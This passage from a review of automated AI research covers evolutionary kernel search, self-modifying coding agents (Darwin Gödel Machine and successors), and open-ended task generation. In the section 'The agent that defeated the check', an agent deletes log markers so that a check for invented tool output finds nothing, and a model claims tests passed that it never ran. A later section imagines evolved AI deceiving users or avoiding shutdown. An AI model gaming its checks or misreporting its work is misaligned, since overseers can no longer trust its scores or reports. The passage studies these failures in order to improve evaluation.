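A second search improved how Google's chips divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the one written by experts, and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up a fraction $f$ of training time, where

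$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01,\qquad f\approx0.05.$$

The improvement was large but applied to only about a twentieth of the work, so the overall gain was just 1 percent. That may still save a great deal of money for a company that trains models as large as Gemini.

AlphaEvolve also made one configuration of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, 32 percent faster. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future Google chip. The chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct, but their ordinary design tools found the same saving independently.

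These figures all come from Google, and outsiders can't examine its data centres. Still, a deployed program has to keep working on jobs that were not part of the search, which is a harder test than most of the benchmarks above. The deployed results are therefore the strongest evidence that evolutionary search can be worth its cost in AI development. They are weaker evidence about research more broadly, because engineers knew exactly what they wanted to improve and could measure it.

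### How new the ideas are

The nanoGPT speedrun lets researchers compare agents' ideas with human ones on the same task. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, sorted all 77 records by the depth and origin of the idea. Only one, the Muon optimizer, counted as a breakthrough. People invented it for the speedrun, and developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

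Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. These agents improved distributed training, merged steps of a calculation into one kernel, improved a kernel's use of memory and changed a training schedule. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. Station, the agent behind the last one, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months.

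Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. METR found the four similar to a random sample of recent human records. The contest's history also doesn't show how much compute the agents used, how many of their attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

Shallow ideas can also be valuable. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5, for a total speed-up of 31 times. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, compared with 1.6 times for ideas invented in the contest. A system that only finds, adapts and combines known techniques could therefore be very useful, at least while a training recipe still lags behind published research.

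That source of gains can run out. Only one of the first 20 speedrun records introduced an invention, but a third of the later ones did. The agents' results are weaker once inventions are needed. In an earlier experiment described in Prime Intellect's repository, Claude and Codex cut a 3,500-step recipe to 2,930 and 2,950 steps, starting partly from public human work. In one phase, a novelty check excluded known methods and changes to settings. Neither agent improved the baseline then, according to a company post reproduced by Trendshift, a site that tracks software projects.

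The novelty rule was strict. Two-thirds of the later human records would probably have failed it too, because METR classified them as importing or adapting existing ideas. A new method also often needs tuning before it beats an old one. The failure is still informative, because the same agents made steady progress when they could use familiar methods.

ASI-ARCH shows a similar pattern in a larger sample. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component in the designs. It attributed 10.1 percent of the components in all 1,773 designs to original ideas, but only 6.6 percent in the 105 successful ones. It attributed 38.2 percent of components overall to the system's own earlier experiments, and 44.8 percent in the successful designs. These labels are rough, because a language model can easily mistake an obscure published idea for a new one, but they suggest that the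 search gained more from learning which known components work together than from inventing new ones.

Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new methods reflects the speedrun or a limit of the models. In a few trial runs, it gave agents a tool for searching papers and found them slightly less creative than agents without one. The speedrun may also discourage new methods, because they have to compete immediately with a recipe that people have tuned for years. Running the same agents on a problem with little published work would help distinguish the two explanations, though a human record for comparison would be harder to find.

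## Letting the agent rewrite its own code

A system that finds a faster GPU kernel or a better training recipe doesn't get much better at finding the next one. EvoX rewrote its own selection rule, but the language model that wrote the candidates worked the same way throughout. In other systems, the candidates are versions of the searching agent itself. A coding agent edits a copy of its own source code, and if the copy programs better, it may also make better edits in the next round.

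### Proof or experiment

The idea is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, in *Goedel Machines*, as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the machine starts with a goal, written as a utility function, and axioms that describe its hardware, its software and the known properties of its environment. It searches through pairs of programs and proofs until it finds a program that would change its software and a proof that running that program will increase utility. It then runs the program.

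The machine can rewrite any part of itself. It may delete the proof searcher, or even change the utility function if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Because utility can include all future reward, the machine would also reject a change that helps now but makes later improvements harder. But the guarantee depends on how good the axioms and the goal are, and a proof based on a wrong description of the world can still lead to a bad change.

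In practice, nobody can prove such things about a coding agent. A new testing tool might help an agent built on one language model and hinder an agent built on another, and no known axioms predict which will happen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. The system makes the change, runs the new agent on programming tasks and records the score. This makes self-modification feasible, but the score covers only a sample of tasks and measures how well the agent works now, not how well its descendants will.

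### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

1. The archive starts with one simple coding agent. It has a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands, and an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive, using the formula below.
3. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
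4. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
5. The evaluator gives the child 10 programming tasks. A child that does well enough gets about 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the leading agents get 200 in total.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Each run produced 80 new agents. The agents could change their tools and the way they worked, but not the evaluator, the instructions given to o1 or the rule for choosing parents.

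Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight and its chance of selection are

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

ShinkaEvolve's rule has the same form but compares each score with the median instead of a fixed 0.5. Here is the result for three invented agents.

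| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.50 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 18% |
| Average | 0.35 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 65% |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 17% |

The strong agent would have had a 69 percent chance of being selected before it had any children, but after nine, its chance is barely higher than the weak agent's. Only working children count, so producing broken ones never lowers an agent's priority.

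### What self-modification added

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects that people have checked are solvable, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks it was tested on, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is almost a third smaller, as expected when the same tasks are used to pick the best agent and to report its score. The SWE-bench score may be too high for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks used in the search.

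The agents' improvements were ordinary software engineering. One agent rewrote the editing tool so that it could replace a single passage in a file if that passage occurred only once. Many later agents descended from this one. Others changed their code to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and hill climbing would have discarded both.

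Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The search made almost no progress without an archive. In the fourth row, which isolates self-modification, the starting agent edits all the others and never benefits from their improvements. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11 points, and 10 of the 24 points gained on Polyglot.

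Those last points may partly reflect a larger budget. The complete SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 for the same number of agents. The fixed-editor version's progress had slowed early, however, so more money might not have helped it much. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

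In the complete system, 51 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made every change. This is a more direct sign that the agents became better editors.

### Transfer to other models and languages

Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved the winning agents to other language models and to the other benchmark to test whether the improvements were specific to one model or benchmark.

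| Search benchmark | Test | Starting agent | Agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

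An agent developed only on Python tasks also did about as well in other programming languages as one developed on all of them.

The agent found on SWE-bench transferred well, but the one found on Polyglot gained only slightly more than one percentage point with stronger models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count the small gains as evidence of generality too, but gains this small are weak evidence. The crude editing tool probably explains part of the difference. Having to overwrite whole files is a serious handicap in a large project, so fixing the tool lets a stronger model use more of its ability. Most Polyglot tasks need only one new file, so a strong model can do them without much help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that with better models, simpler scaffolds are enough for current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder tasks to need features such as external memory.

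### Why a good agent can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents that are good at programming tasks, on the assumption that they will also be good at improving themselves. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants, both for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, a self-improving agent that builds on its best version. The correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each score, ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for only about 7 to 20 percent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

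The score is a poor guide to which agent to modify next. A change can raise the score now but make the code harder to modify, or the reverse. Some of the mismatch between the score and later improvement may also be noise, because a score based on 60 tasks is imprecise.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tests passed by everyone in the clade and divides by the number taken:

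$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of }a}{\text{tests taken in the clade of }a}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 15 and 18. Agent B passes only 21, but its children pass 30 and 33. A's clade has passed 63 of 180 tests, or 35 percent, and B's has passed 84, or 47 percent. The system would favor modifying B, although A itself passes more tests.

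The system chooses by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a plausible success rate at random from a range that narrows as the agent's clade takes more tests, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent whose clade has taken few tests can therefore still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the system makes the draws less random.

The other change is to test agents one task at a time. After $N$ tests, the system aims for about $N^{0.6}$ agents, so 800 tests cover about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually runs 60 tests on each working agent, so 800 tests would cover only 13.

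With 800 tests and the same language models, the clade rule reached 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0 percent for SICA. All three began with an agent that scored 40 percent. The clade rule beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on SWE-bench and about two on Polyglot, a margin too small to rank the methods. The difference in computation is clearer. The clade rule used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385, though part of the difference comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

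The clade measure also predicted descendants better, with weighted correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues removed the most closely related test results from the prediction to avoid circularity. But they calculated each method's correlation on the agents that method had produced, so the figures don't compare the measures on the same family tree.

A larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The best check on this result is the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in Verified. The starting agent solved 72 of them (34.8 percent), the evolved agent 83 (40.1 percent), and SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, 82 (39.6 percent) with the same language model. It is fair to call the evolved design "human-level" on this benchmark and to conclude that about two-thirds of the gain carried over to new tasks.

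Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of a clade's future could act as a Gödel machine, under assumptions such as repeatable tests and proofs that use no resources. The theorem explains why they chose this measure, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the actual system, which can only estimate the measure from the descendants produced so far.

Other successors change different parts of the process. Each change to an agent is usually based on one agent's attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets an agent compare its own attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a newer system that solved 78.3 percent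 of the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, but that system used a different language model, so the higher score doesn't show that its method of self-improvement is better.

### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 decides what to change by following instructions that people wrote for coding agents and that the agent can't edit. This setup works only if the tested skill is also the one needed for self-modification, because getting better at grading mathematics, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing Python.

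*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, puts both skills into one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent reads earlier results and rewrites the program, including its own code. People still set the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

They tried the system on two tasks outside coding. In the first, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In the second, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the agent on making the robot walk, and the final test scored it on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

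| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement. An agent that fixed only the format and guessed would get about half of an evenly split set of papers right. Comparing the hyperagents with the version that people adapted by hand is more informative. The hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant, so they appear to have replaced the manual adaptation without clearly beating it. On Polyglot, where no adaptation was necessary, they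 gained about as much as the original system.

Some changes to the meta agent were sensible. It wrote code to track scores across generations and created a memory file for its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. It recommended combining the two.

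To test whether the meta agent had become better at improving other agents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it make 50 new task agents, and measured how much better the best one scored than the starting agent on test problems. They call this gain imp@50.

| What they transferred | imp@50 |
|---|---|
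| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system of this kind can learn to improve agents, not just do tasks. Nearly all the benefit came with the meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. The size of the gain is less certain, because the starting agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A meta agent that had learned to fix this on earlier tasks would raise the score a lot just by doing so. When the search started from an existing grader that worked, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 0.561 to 0.601.

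### Whether this is recursive self-improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows modest recursive self-improvement, since improved agents were better than the original at finding further improvements. The transferred meta agent is clearer evidence of this. Neither result shows that progress speeds up, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

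These systems are also limited because they change only the agent scaffold. The language model does most of the reasoning, and its weights stay the same. A better scaffold lets the model use more of its ability, but eventually little unused ability is left. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and update the model, which would take far more computation. AlphaEvolve did make the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, slightly more efficient, but this did not make the model better at finding further improvements.

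A rising benchmark score can't settle whether improvement is accelerating. The score also rises when a fixed editor makes more attempts, and it has to slow down as it approaches 100 percent. A better test would save the improver at several points in a run and give each saved version the same job, with the same starting agent, language model, budget and unseen tasks. Let $G_0$ be the gain achieved by the original improver, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ the gains achieved by versions saved after one and two equal periods of self-modification. The improver has become better if $G_1>G_0$. Its improvement is speeding up only if

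$$G_2-G_1>G_1-G_0.$$

If each step is instead a fraction $r<1$ of the one before, the total improvement cannot exceed $(G_1-G_0)/(1-r)$. With a first step of 10 points and $r=0.5$, the improver would gain at most 20 points however long it ran. Measuring differences this small would require repeated runs. The starting agent should already work, so that repairing its output format doesn't count as a breakthrough. The score should also have plenty of room to rise.

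The mathematics-grading experiment provides only $G_0$ and one later value, so it can't show acceleration. A related experiment shows little sign of it. When the search started from the transferred agents and the meta agent could keep rewriting itself, the test score reached 0.640 after 200 rounds, barely higher than the 0.630 reached after 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen. After 200 rounds from scratch, the score was 0.610, a difference from 0.640 that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that gains become harder at higher scores. This is a reasonable explanation for the plateau, but the claim of compounding improvement still has little support.

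### The agent that defeated the check

Reward hacking of ordinary evaluators is common, but a self-modifying agent can also change the records an evaluator relies on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues documented a case of this while using the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. The fault was that, with very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

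The evaluator detected this by looking for markers that the agent's software added to the log. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements, such as deleting the invented output. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found nothing even though the fault remained.

The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that such tricks were more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it helped but wasn't enough, because the check depended on a log that the agent produced. A record of tool use kept outside the agent's software would have been harder to defeat. The archive stored every modification, so people could trace what had happened, but they still had to inspect a perfect score to learn that it was false.

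This case also weakens the argument that self-improving systems could be directed to make themselves safer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose adding safety to the evaluation criteria, and the agent that scored 1.67 suggests this can work. But the agent that hid the problem scored highest, and the system would have kept it as its best result.

### Evolution outside the breeder's control

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his co-authors call a system evolvable AI if its components, its way of learning and the conditions of its deployment can themselves evolve. According to The NESS (2026), a blog, they distinguish two kinds. In a breeder system, people control the process. In an ecological system, selection comes from the surroundings, so the variants that spread are those best at surviving and getting copied.

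Ecological selection can favor dangerous traits that nobody wants. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because resistant bacteria leave more descendants, and an AI system that deceives its users or avoids being shut down could spread in the same way without anyone designing it to do so. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could also evolve faster than living things, since it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that an AI system could find useful code elsewhere and copy it into itself, much as bacteria take up resistance genes from other lineages.

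According to its abstract in The Living Library, the PNAS paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* proposes that people control which systems can replicate. It also proposes treating variants of a model like genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception is a disadvantage.

One reply is that the systems described above are all breeder systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program written by people selects which agents reproduce, the agents run in isolated containers with time limits, and the search ends after 80 agents. The agents also depend on language models they can't copy. According to the PNAS paper, this kind of control makes a catastrophe less likely. Its warning is mainly about losing that control, and experiments on coding benchmarks are little evidence that this is about to happen.

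The reply is convincing about the current experiments, but the agent that removed the markers shows that a breeder selects for what the test can detect. Dog breeders who judge only appearance can end up with unhealthy dogs even though they control which dogs breed. That problem calls for better evaluation, and controlling replication would not solve it. Central control of agent scaffolds would also be hard to enforce, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues published their code and anyone with access to a capable language model can run it. Access to the models and to large amounts of computing power is easier to restrict, at least until people can download good enough models and run them themselves.

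## Letting the system choose its own problems

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools, but people had chosen its programming tasks, and an agent that solved all of them would have ended the search. AlphaGo's opponents kept getting stronger, but it only learned to play Go. A search needs a source of new tasks and a way to judge which are worth pursuing if it is to continue after reaching its target.

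### Obstacle courses that change with the robots

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019) evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged robots that cross them. A small neural network steers each robot. A short list of numbers specifies each course's stump and step heights, number of steps, gap widths and ground roughness. The robot gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

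POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats four operations, some of them only at intervals.

1. Copy courses on which the robot scores at least 200, and change some of their numbers at random.
2. Test each new course with the network from its parent course, and keep the course only if the score is between 50 and 300.
3. Train every network on its own course.
4. Try the networks from all the other courses on each course, and replace its current network if another does better.

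Suppose a parent's network scores 20 on a new course with a wide gap, 140 on one with low stumps and 320 on one that is almost flat. POET keeps only the course with stumps. The robot makes too little progress on the course with the gap to learn from it, and it has little left to learn on the almost flat one. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, accepted a new problem only if some current solver could already solve it. POET also accepts problems that a solver can probably learn.

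The transfers in step 4 can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to move forward on its knees. A copy of its network was moved to a course with small stumps, where it learned to stand up. When POET moved that network back to the flat course, it soon walked better than the kneeling robot ever did, scoring 349 against 309. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run found a better network. Without transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses.

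Wang and colleagues also trained new networks directly on five difficult courses that POET had solved. None of the five attempts per course scored above 40, because the robots learned to stop in front of obstacles rather than risk a fall. In a second comparison, they trained robots on courses that became gradually harder until they matched the target. These robots often reached the target in the easiest of three classes, but not in the two harder ones.

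That comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets were courses POET had already solved, and the gradual method got only as many training steps as POET had used on each target's direct ancestors. POET also used computation on the rest of its population of up to 20 courses, because nobody could know in advance which would provide useful skills. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

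POET can combine its obstacles in many ways, but it can't add a door or require the robot to carry something. The 2020 follow-up, *Enhanced POET*, says the original still had difficulty balancing creativity and optimization.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

Writing tasks as code removes the restriction to a few kinds of obstacle. It also makes it easy to generate endless tasks that a robot can learn but nobody would care about, such as walking ten metres, then eleven, then twelve. POET's score limits filter tasks only by difficulty, so they can't exclude these.

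*OMNI* (2023), which shares three authors with POET, proposes using a language model to judge which problems are interesting. People recognize interesting problems without being able to define what makes them interesting, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up some of that ability.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) combines this judge with tasks written as code. A language model reads a small batch of related tasks from the archive and writes a new one. The system then finds the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. This check is useful because the whole archive is too long for the first prompt, and because models are often better at evaluating ideas than producing them. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this process to how researchers build on a few earlier works and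 then check the literature before publishing.

The comparison makes repetition easier to spot, provided the system retrieves the right tasks. It helps the judge much less in deciding whether a task is worthwhile.

Generated tasks can also be about AI research. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million research tasks. They cover problems such as language modelling and image classification, and the agent may work on a loss function, an optimizer or an architecture. Early results suggest that training on a larger and more varied set of tasks improves performance on unseen ones. DiscoBench presumably generates so many tasks by combining a limited set of parts, as POET does.

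### Breeding language models on generated tasks

In AC/DC, a system from Sakana AI, the solvers are themselves language models. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, start with three versions of the same base model, typically one trained for general instructions, one for code and one for mathematics. AC/DC makes a child by merging the weights of two parents. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the parents', the child's weights are

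$$\theta_0+w_1(\theta_1-\theta_0)+w_2(\theta_2-\theta_0),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much the child takes from each parent. A mutation then adds some noise to the weights. Neither step requires training, so children are cheap to make.

Every five generations, a larger model called the scientist writes new tasks, each with an answer and code to score it. It makes an existing task harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. A model judge compares the result with the three most similar earlier tasks and rejects repeats. The scientist also has to attempt its own task, which helps find mistakes. AC/DC discards tasks that no model can solve.

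The search keeps 16 models at a time, favouring those that solve tasks on which better models fail. After 50 generations, it picks three or eight models that together solve as many of the generated tasks as possible. Dai and colleagues then measure coverage, the share of questions in ordinary benchmarks that at least one of the chosen models answers correctly.

| Model family | Eight AC/DC models | General model, eight samples | Three starting models, eight samples | Large model, one sample |
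|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 70.2% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.8% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 60.4% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

In the comparison the paper emphasizes, the small models had eight attempts at each question while the large models had one. When a selection method had to choose one of the eight answers, AC/DC beat the large model in only two of the four families.

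A better test of whether evolution added anything is to compare AC/DC with a total of eight samples from the three starting models, which beat it in three families. The Qwen3 result is doubtful because it includes a score of 95.4 on a coding test where three samples reached only 81.6. If that is a misprint for 85.4, AC/DC was slightly ahead. Dai and colleagues object that someone had to choose how to divide the eight samples among the starting models. But that choice took little effort compared with 50 generations of evolution, and only the DeepSeek family shows a large benefit from AC/DC.

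The evidence that new tasks help is also weak. Dai and colleagues report that changing the tasks during the search raised the coverage of eight Qwen2.5 models from 64.3 to 67.9 percent. The lower figure comes from generation 5 of an AC/DC run, before the first new tasks, and the higher one from finished runs. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of new tasks and 45 more generations. They argue that a search on fixed tasks would have stagnated by then, but a full run on fixed tasks would have tested this directly.

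Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC's invention is also limited, because the scientist model never changes and merging mostly recombines skills the starting models already have.

### Picbreeder with and without people

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures together from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network generated each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. A user picked the most appealing of several pictures, the site produced variations of it, and the user picked again. Users could publish their results for others to evolve further. Faces, animals and vehicles emerged although nobody had set them as targets, which made the site a standard example of open-ended search.

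Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site with AI agents in place of the users. At the start of a session, an agent sees 100 pictures from the shared archive, including popular, recent and random ones, and either continues from one or starts afresh. In each of 20 generations, it chooses parents from 15 pictures. It then publishes one picture with a title. Other model calls rate the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

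Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* says the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. However, the prompt told them to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. Picbreeder's original users had no such instruction, so the agents' search was less free than theirs.

The agents kept returning to the same parents and rarely started afresh, which filled the archives with near-copies of a few fox and fishbone shapes. They also seemed to make smaller leaps, though this is the researchers' interpretation of two examples rather than a measurement. One human line of pictures went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A similar car by the agents came from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

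Earle and colleagues then gave the agents different personalities, such as a bored teenager or someone drawn to overlapping feathers. Before each session, the system drew one at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Who chose the pictures | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions | Balance of family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
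| Agents without personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The first score measures how closely the archive's pictures match 1,824 common nouns. To measure variety, the researchers convert the pictures, or captions written by a model, into points in space and pick a set $C$ of 100 points far from one another. The score is

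$$\max_x\ \min_{c\in C} d(x,c),$$

the distance $d$ from the most isolated point $x$ to its nearest representative. A family tree is more balanced when new pictures descend from many parents rather than a few. Random choices also produce a balanced tree, so balance alone is no sign of creativity.

Without personalities, the agents' pictures looked more like real objects than randomly chosen pictures did, but were hardly more varied. A pool of 10 personalities didn't increase variety much, because each agent could keep finding pictures that suited its taste. One agent looking for the red of terracotta clay published a series of almost identical red squares. A pool of 1,000 personalities did increase variety. An agent then rarely found a picture made to its taste and probably had to continue from something unfamiliar. Making a quarter of the choices during a session at random also increased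 variety, but made the pictures less clear.

Giving the agents more memory did not reliably help. Agents that saw one previous step did better than those that saw none, but agents that saw ten produced many images of soda cans viewed from above. The fixed session length may also have held the agents back. The median human session lasted 11 generations and the longest lasted 765, but agents that could choose when to stop quickly published minor variations.

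Sakana AI thinks people are better than the agents at noticing a lucky accident, developing it and then making a larger leap. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't show what the agents lack. Encouragingly, when the researchers changed individual weights in the network behind a skull the agents had evolved, the picture changed smoothly and usually still looked like a skull. In earlier work, a skull trained directly towards a target image had broken up more easily, though the two differed in other ways.

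### When the judge is wrong

Careful measurement usually exposes a false gain in a training recipe, but no comparable measurement shows whether a task was interesting. A judge trained on human writing may reward tasks merely for resembling what people have called interesting, and a search that produces thousands of candidates will find some that score well for this reason. If the judge's scores are also used to measure success, these mistakes make the search look more successful.

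In the Picbreeder experiment, for example, meaningless, mostly grey patterns made up 10 to 20 percent of the archive in the setting with 1,000 personalities and were almost absent in other settings. Yet this setting had the highest caption variety, slightly above the human archive's. The captioning model evidently described different patterns as different things. It was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had chosen the pictures, so the measure could miss the same flaws the agents missed. Earle and colleagues noticed the problem by looking at the pictures.

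Some agents may have been following instructions, since three of the 40 personalities listed in the paper call for images like bad television reception or similar video effects. The variety score would still be misleading. Checking a research problem is much harder than looking at a picture, because it may take months of work to learn whether the problem leads to useful results.

The judge can also reject something valuable, because a model trained on past writing may not recognize the value of ideas whose use nobody has described yet.

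Proponents reply that an imperfect judge is better than none. *OMNI* argues that interestingness is too hard to capture in a hand-written formula. Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, also proposes such a judge, which Air Street Press calls a "stopgap". The judge can at least preserve ideas that are not useful yet but may later combine with others.

This is a good argument for letting a model decide what to store, because a bad choice wastes only some space and computation. It is less convincing if every accepted task leads to a training run that uses a lot of compute, or if the same judge also decides whether the search succeeded.

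As a partial check, AC/DC had three experts review 47 tasks generated by its scientist model. They rated 98 percent as correct, 69 percent as unlike standard benchmarks and 38 percent as creative. Of 49 tasks from existing benchmarks, they rated 10 percent as unlike standard benchmarks and 6 percent as creative. Novelty did little for performance, since removing the filter against similar tasks lowered coverage with Qwen2 by only about half a percentage point.

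Newer models may be better at judging what is interesting, but general ability doesn't guarantee it. In the Picbreeder experiment, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushroom shapes. A direct test would run two searches with the same amount of computation, one guided by a model's judgement and one choosing at random among learnable tasks, and compare their agents on problems that appeared in neither search. If the agents from the model-guided search did no better, the model's judgement of what is interesting would not be helping them learn.

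## Tests of research done without human direction

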